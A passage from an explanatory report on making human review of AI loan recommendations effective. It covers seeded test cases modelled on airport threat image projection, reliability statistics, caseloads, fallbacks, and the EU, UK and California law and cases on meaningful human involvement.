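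The traffic light is more than a nudge, because it gives physicians new information about which recommendations are wrong. Its value depends on the other models detecting the errors. They may easily detect planted errors but make the same mistakes as a strong model. The light would then be green beside a wrong recommendation, and the reviewer might read the case less carefully than without the light. A bank that adds such a light should measure the catch rate separately for green cases. Six cases also can't show whether reviewers would still look at the light after six months.

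An easier option is to change how the screen describes the system's accuracy. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow wrong suggestions and less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone.

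In another experiment, however, people who had both a warning and the AI still made more errors than people with no AI. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier research that found no difference between the two wordings. A bank loses nothing by writing "wrong about 8 times in 100" instead of "92% accurate", but the change probably won't help much.

Designers can also add a question to the review screen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts shown to people using AI to help them write. A prompt to examine the assumptions behind the AI's plan reduced over-reliance without adding mental effort. Participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, although it worked less well, so a staff survey is a poor way to choose between prompts.

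For a loan, the screen might read "This recommendation assumes an income of $3,000 a month", with the payslip beside it. Showing them together also makes the check quicker, which seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

### Seeded cases

A bank can place test cases with known wrong recommendations in an officer's ordinary queue. These seeded cases measure the catch rate directly, and they may keep officers alert by making errors less rare. Anthropic's fake dangerous command was a single seeded case for each tester. Airports do the same thing continuously, with a technology called threat image projection:

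1. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener presses a button on suspecting a threat.
3. A message immediately tells the screener whether the threat was a test. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe separate messages for a test that the screener found, a test that the screener missed, and an alarm on a bag with no test in it.
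4. After finding a test image, the screener examines the same bag again without it. If the bag contained no test image, staff search it.

#### How many to insert

Airports insert test images into 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. If test cases made up 2% of a bank's queue, an officer with 60 applications a day would get slightly more than one test a day. At seven minutes each, the tests would take about eight minutes a day.

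Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at one European airport to find out how many tests each screener needs to take before good screeners can be told from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

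The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a reliability of r changes with k times as many tests:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If 100 tests give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 takes nearly 390. With only 20 tests, reliability would be about 0.32, so roughly two-thirds of the variation between people's scores would be due to luck. A bank's figures would differ, but it would face the same problem.

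Suppose an officer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%, so the officer may miss anywhere from half of such errors to one in seven. At a seeding rate of 2%, an officer who handles 1,000 applications a year would need the whole year to see 20 seeded errors. If 20 such officers together catch 280 of 400, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%. The bank should therefore base policy on the team's figure and use individual results mainly as feedback.

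#### How realistic they must be

If seeded cases look artificial, officers may learn to spot the tests instead of the errors. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 airport test images. In about one image in six, the threat was visibly out of line with the objects around it. For example, a bomb might lie at an odd angle in a tray. These threats were easier to find, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that, without such flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the tests instead of 11.7%.

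Flaws were much rarer when the machine placed the threat in a packed bag than among loose items in a tray. For a bank, the best material is probably an old application that the system got wrong, with the names and dates changed. An invented file may contain inconsistencies that give it away.

Buser and colleagues also checked whether scores on the inserted images predict performance on real threats. They used 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item 79% of the time on average. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had estimated odds of finding the item about 1.5 times as high, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 85%.

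Screeners found a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items, so a bank should assume that its seeded catch rate overstates the real one. A rising catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are improving. Scores at the airport rose over four years, perhaps because screeners got better, came to recognise the images, or both. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

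#### Which errors to include

Seeded cases seem to help people find mainly the kind of error those cases contain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of similar letters for a rare T or O. Adding screens that contained a target made the students better at finding targets on the ordinary screens.

When 80% of the extra screens contained one of the two letters, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared on the extra screens. Students could improve without feedback, though only those who received it got better at detecting the less common letter.

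Searching for letters is very different from assessing loans. Still, if a bank seeds only misread payslips, its officers may check payslips more carefully but not property valuations. The seeded cases should cover every kind of error that auditors find, and a few that nobody has seen yet.

Seeding may also lead officers to override more correct recommendations, because it makes errors seem more common than they are. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20 cases per 1,000 and seeding doubles the apparent rate. If the officer with a d′ of 2.0 from the previous section adjusted fully to that rate, they would catch about two more real errors per 1,000 cases and reverse about three more correct recommendations. This is a net benefit only if missing an error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a wrong override. The bank should also seed some cases in which the recommendation looks doubtful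 but is correct, so that it can measure harmful overrides as well as caught errors.

#### Keeping them out of real decisions

Airports protect passengers by making the screener examine the bag again. A bank should go further and use complete test files that are separate from real applications, because a technical fault could otherwise turn a planted "decline" into a real rejection. A hidden marker on each test file should block letters, credit checks and payments, and exclude the file from override rates, calibration checks and training data. Officers sometimes phone an applicant's employer, so each test file also needs an employer phone number that a colleague will answer.

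Officers should know that seeded cases exist, as the airport's screeners did, but not which ones they are. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Doing this at a bank would give officers a reason to look for the tests and warn one another about them.

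### Workload, breaks and practice

There is less evidence for other ways of arranging the work. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single permission requests, which may mean that people engage more with fewer, larger decisions. A bank could ask an officer to approve a complete loan offer once, rather than the income figure, the valuation and the letter separately. But an error in one part may then be harder to notice.

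**Caseloads and breaks.** EU rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports two tests of longer sessions. In a laboratory, screeners worked for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. The breaks had no effect on performance, although long sessions may have caused more distress. In a four-month field study with sessions of up to an hour, detection fell over time only when screeners had to examine many images per minute. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

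For a bank, these results support a limit on files per hour more than a compulsory break every 20 minutes. The ICO likewise tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload. At 600 files a day, raising the time per file from seven minutes to eight would add ten hours of work a day, or about one and a half officers.

**Rotation.** Airport screeners usually rotate among four positions, including the X-ray screen and manual search, about every 20 minutes. Buser's laboratory study tested breaks, not rotation, so it doesn't show whether changing tasks helps. A bank's officers could alternate between reviewing recommendations, deciding cases alone and auditing colleagues' files. This would at least give them varied practice, but each switch takes time.

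**Unaided cases.** No trial described so far shows how many unaided cases a person needs to keep a skill, and the colonoscopy studies didn't compare different amounts of practice. In the earlier example, officers who had used the AI all year were nine percentage points more accurate with it than without it. Removing it from one case in 20 would lower overall accuracy by just under half a point. The bank can avoid much of that loss by showing the officer the recommendation after they have decided, and asking them to review the case again if it differs from their decision.

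Loan outcomes arrive too late for officers to learn as quickly as the participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment did. Seeded and audited cases can give officers faster feedback, but on far fewer decisions.

**Accountability.** A bank can hold officers responsible for how they decide, such as whether they checked the documents and recorded their evidence, rather than for whether each loan was repaid. Officers who are blamed whenever an override ends in default have a good reason to stop overriding, much as some bail judges seem to have followed recommendations to avoid blame. None of the trials above tested accountability for the process, so the case for it rests on this reasoning. Checks on the process can also become a formality, because an officer can open every document without reading any of them.

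### When the catch rate falls

The bank should decide in advance what it will do if officers start to miss more errors. Suppose the team catches 280 of 400 seeded errors in spring and 240 of 400 in summer. The fall from 70% to 60% is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. If one officer goes from 14 out of 20 to 12 out of 20, the fall is also 10 points but less than one standard error, so the bank has no reason to act on it.

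Before changing anything, the bank should check that the summer tests weren't harder. This is easier if every quarter's tests have the same mix of easy and difficult cases. The right response then depends on where the extra misses are.

| What the bank finds | Response | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers miss more when they handle many files per hour | Reduce volume by capping files per hour | Applicants wait longer |
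| The misses involve one kind of error | Retrain officers with recent examples of it | The benefit may not extend to other errors |
| Misses rise everywhere and the cause is unclear | Add a second check to the most expensive cases | Each of those cases takes twice the work |
| The AI itself has become less accurate | Suspend its recommendations in the affected cases | Officers must decide alone |

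Two officers often miss the same errors, so a second check adds less than it would if their misses were unrelated. If each officer catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second catches only 30% of what the first missed, the total is 72%. Becker and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether a second person reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. The second officer should at least decide without seeing the first one's answer.

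A confirmed software fault justifies suspending the system immediately. If there is no confirmed fault, the bank can check whether the advice helps by comparing officers' first judgements with their final decisions on a random sample of audited cases. Suppose that, in 400 such cases, seeing the recommendation led officers to correct 24 wrong answers and abandon 40 right ones. Accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 76%, a net loss of 16 correct decisions, or two standard errors, and officers would probably do better without the advice. In the heart-sound trial, participants were already better off without the advice when the AI was 60% accurate. Seeded errors can't show whether the advice helps overall, because the AI is wrong in all of them and its advice can only do harm.

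The ICO suggests having a fallback, agreeing how long it will be used while developers repair the system, and being ready to move to partly or wholly manual work. A bank needs to check that it has enough staff for this. In the earlier example, its ten officers have time for only 600 of the 2,100 applications that arrive each day. If the fault also affects the automated decisions, most applicants will have to wait or the bank will need other trained staff. It should decide in advance which applications take priority, and practise the switch to manual work on an ordinary day. During the repair, the system can keep running in the background so the bank can compare its recommendations with officers' unaided decisions before anyone relies on it again.

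## What laws and courts accept as real human involvement

A bank that audits overrides and plants test cases among real ones has evidence of whether its officers' review works, which a regulator or court may ask to see. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, describes two legal roles for human review. Such review can determine whether a decision counts as automated, which affects the rights of the person concerned, and it can also be a legal requirement.

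### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 lets an organisation automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

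Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if an officer makes the decision, so a bank has a reason to claim that one did. But guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2017 require the officer's involvement to be meaningful, not a token review. If an officer accepts a "decline" without examining the file, the decision still counts as solely automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated scores, and lenders decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

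The Court set no percentage for what counts as drawing strongly on the AI, so many lenders can't be sure whether they do. In the earlier example, Reviewer A approved 35 of the 300 applicants whom the AI would have declined, following 88% of those recommendations. Whether A drew strongly on the AI probably depends less on that percentage than on what A did before declining the other 265.

Applicants can also ask how an automated decision was made. In February 2025, the Court ruled that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation considers the answer a trade secret, it must take that claim to the competent authority or court rather than refuse to answer.

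In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that automation could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI rules didn't include this change, and the original Article 22 still applied in October 2026.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, which cut off their income from the platform. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam to find out what data the decisions were based on. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the appeal, in which Uber said that a risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal. But Uber had not given the drivers a hearing or contacted them personally.

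In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had seen no examples or figures of cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the ruling overturned the lower court's finding, so the decisions counted as solely automated.

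The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

The reviewers in Kraków may have been diligent, but Uber lost the point because it couldn't prove that they were. The case is a warning for a bank whose log records only acceptances and overrides. A few files showing that an officer phoned the applicant and then changed the decision would be better evidence than a written policy requiring review.

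A later case against Uber concerned decisions that no human reviewed. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French regulator that first received the drivers' complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

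Uber disputes much of this and has appealed. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*).

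If the Dutch authority's decision is upheld on appeal, human review after an automated action takes effect may not be enough. The authority treated even temporary deactivations as significant because drivers couldn't earn money through Uber during them. A bank could face the same argument if its software freezes an account on a fraud alert and staff don't review it until three days later.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

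The UK had almost the same rule as the EU until February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether there is meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person, such as credit scoring.

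Organisations in the UK can now automate most significant decisions if they give the person affected information about the decision and let them respond to it, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has yet to finish its guidance on the new rules. It published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), in March. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

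The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment software, sets out the regulator's basic test. Involvement is meaningful if a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate doesn't meet this test. People who helped to design the software don't count either, because they did their work long before anyone applied for the job.

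The ICO found evidence that most of the employers it contacted were using their software to make decisions, though they believed it only supported them. In one of its case studies, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject each candidate.

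The same process can therefore involve a person meaningfully for one candidate and not for another, so averages are unreliable evidence. Suppose the bank's officers spend 13.5 minutes on each recommended approval and 30 seconds on each recommended decline. If there are equal numbers of both, the average of seven minutes per file looks adequate, even though the declined applicants have had almost no review. The bank should report review times separately for approvals and declines.

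Employers couldn't consistently show the ICO how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when applications piled up. The ICO's separate guidance on human review recommends manageable caseloads.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that reviewers should feel confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. The ICO also warned that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A bank with a low override rate needs other evidence of careful review, such as results from seeded cases, although the low rate is not a breach in itself.

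According to the ICO, an employer has two lawful options. It can make human involvement meaningful for every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. The second option is often more honest for a bank with many simple applications. An applicant who knows that software declined them and can get an officer to look again may be better off than one whose file an officer signed off on in 30 seconds.

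### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Under the GDPR, a bank can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by properly involving a person. The AI Act goes further and requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

These duties don't apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed them, came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

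Article 14 is mainly about how the provider, usually the developer, designs the system. In the current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
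- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

All five requirements cover what reviewers must be able to do, and none sets a result they must achieve, such as a minimum catch rate. The requirement about automation bias looks especially weak, because flawed advice misled even AI-trained physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues.

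Article 14 does, however, state the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could argue that reviewers who miss most errors don't serve that aim. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

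Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. This division of work leaves a gap because the provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the bank decides whether an officer has seven minutes or 40 seconds to act on it.

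Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A lender needs its logs for much longer, because loan outcomes take years to become known. The GDPR limits how long organisations can keep personal data, so the lender should write down why it needs to keep the logs that long.

Nobody can yet say exactly what will satisfy Article 14. Systems that follow the EU's official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but most of those standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, lists likely failures, such as a screen that presents its output as settled or an override that requires escalation.

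### California's rules and the Cigna denials

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but California has two rules about human review. From January 2027, its privacy regulations will impose duties on businesses that use technology to make significant decisions without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover lending, though California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial-privacy rules.

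Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI can't deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a physician or another qualified professional can do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

A dispute about the insurer Cigna shows why a doctor's signature may not be enough to count as real human involvement. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, which checked whether a test or procedure was on Cigna's list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a Cigna doctor could sign the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over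 two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At seven minutes each, they would take 35,000.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine, relatively cheap procedures and only matches codes, so it isn't AI. Cigna also said PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment.

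Some of this is fair, since a simple matching tool may well pay most claims faster, and a denial after treatment doesn't stop the treatment, though it can still leave the patient with the bill. But faster payment of approved claims doesn't explain how a doctor could judge a denied one in about a second. Either a mismatch between codes requires no medical judgement and the doctor's signature adds nothing, or it requires judgement that the doctor had no time to exercise. The problem would be the same with a paper checklist, so it makes little difference whether the tool is called "AI".

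### Green's objection

Legal scholars and computer scientists have questioned whether laws should rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to a human safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer, who had little power to prevent it, instead of on the people who chose the system.

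A privacy specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly worries that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop thinking about the AI once a person is checking it.

Much of the evidence supports Green's first point. Few of Anthropic's testers rejected a clearly dangerous command, and most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm. Those judges had all the authority and discretion the ICO asks for. An organisation can therefore pass the legal test for meaningful involvement and still make worse decisions than its software would on its own.

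But some of those judges beat the algorithm, and staff at the child-abuse hotline seemed to notice faulty scores, so "can't" is too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody should assume reviewers catch errors without testing whether they do.

Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that it has safeguards besides human oversight. High-risk systems must meet separate requirements for accuracy and data quality, and the oversight required by Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. On paper, a provider can't excuse a bad model by adding a reviewer, but it isn't yet clear whether regulators will enforce the Act that way.

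Another reply is that a human reviewer can listen to the person affected. An Uber driver accused of taking a detour might have explained that a road was closed, and the reviewer wouldn't have had to spot the error unaided. This is a good argument for the right to contest a decision, but a much weaker one for having an officer check every file without hearing from the people affected. The right to contest also doesn't help people who never complain.

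Green proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, and the forum essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends the same. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

This would improve on Article 14 because it would require evidence that reviewers do catch errors, not only that they could. A bank could adapt it by having its board or supervisor approve the evidence, since a public vote would be impractical. The main weakness is that evidence gathered before launch goes out of date. Anthropic's testers seemed to become less careful within a single session, and nobody knows how they would do after a year. An approval should therefore expire unless the organisation keeps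 testing its reviewers.

### Records that match each demand

Few of these laws specify what evidence an organisation must keep. The table lists suggested records for a bank, with one row for health insurers.

| Legal demand | Source | Record that would help to prove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers understand the system's limits | AI Act, Article 14 | Training on this system's known errors, with test results |
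| Reviewers stay aware of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14 | Catch rates on seeded cases, repeated every quarter |
| Reviewers interpret the output correctly | AI Act, Article 14 | Override rates at each confidence score, compared with cases where the score was hidden |
| Reviewers can override | AI Act, Article 14; UK and California rules | Overrides with reasons, and proof that each took effect before the bank sent its letter |
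| Someone can stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | Dated report of a practice switch to manual work |
| Reviewers have competence, training, authority and support | AI Act, Article 26 | Named reviewers, their approval limits and their daily caseloads |
| A person was meaningfully involved in this decision | GDPR, Article 22; UK Article 22A | Documents opened and time spent on this file, plus audits of accepted declines |
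| People can obtain human intervention and contest a decision | GDPR, Article 22; UK Article 22C | Each request, what the person said, who reconsidered the case and whether the decision changed |
| The organisation can explain an automated decision | GDPR, Article 15 | The explanation it sent, with the model version and the data behind the decision |
| A qualified professional considered the patient's circumstances | California Senate Bill 1120 | The clinical records opened before the denial, and a reason specific to the patient |
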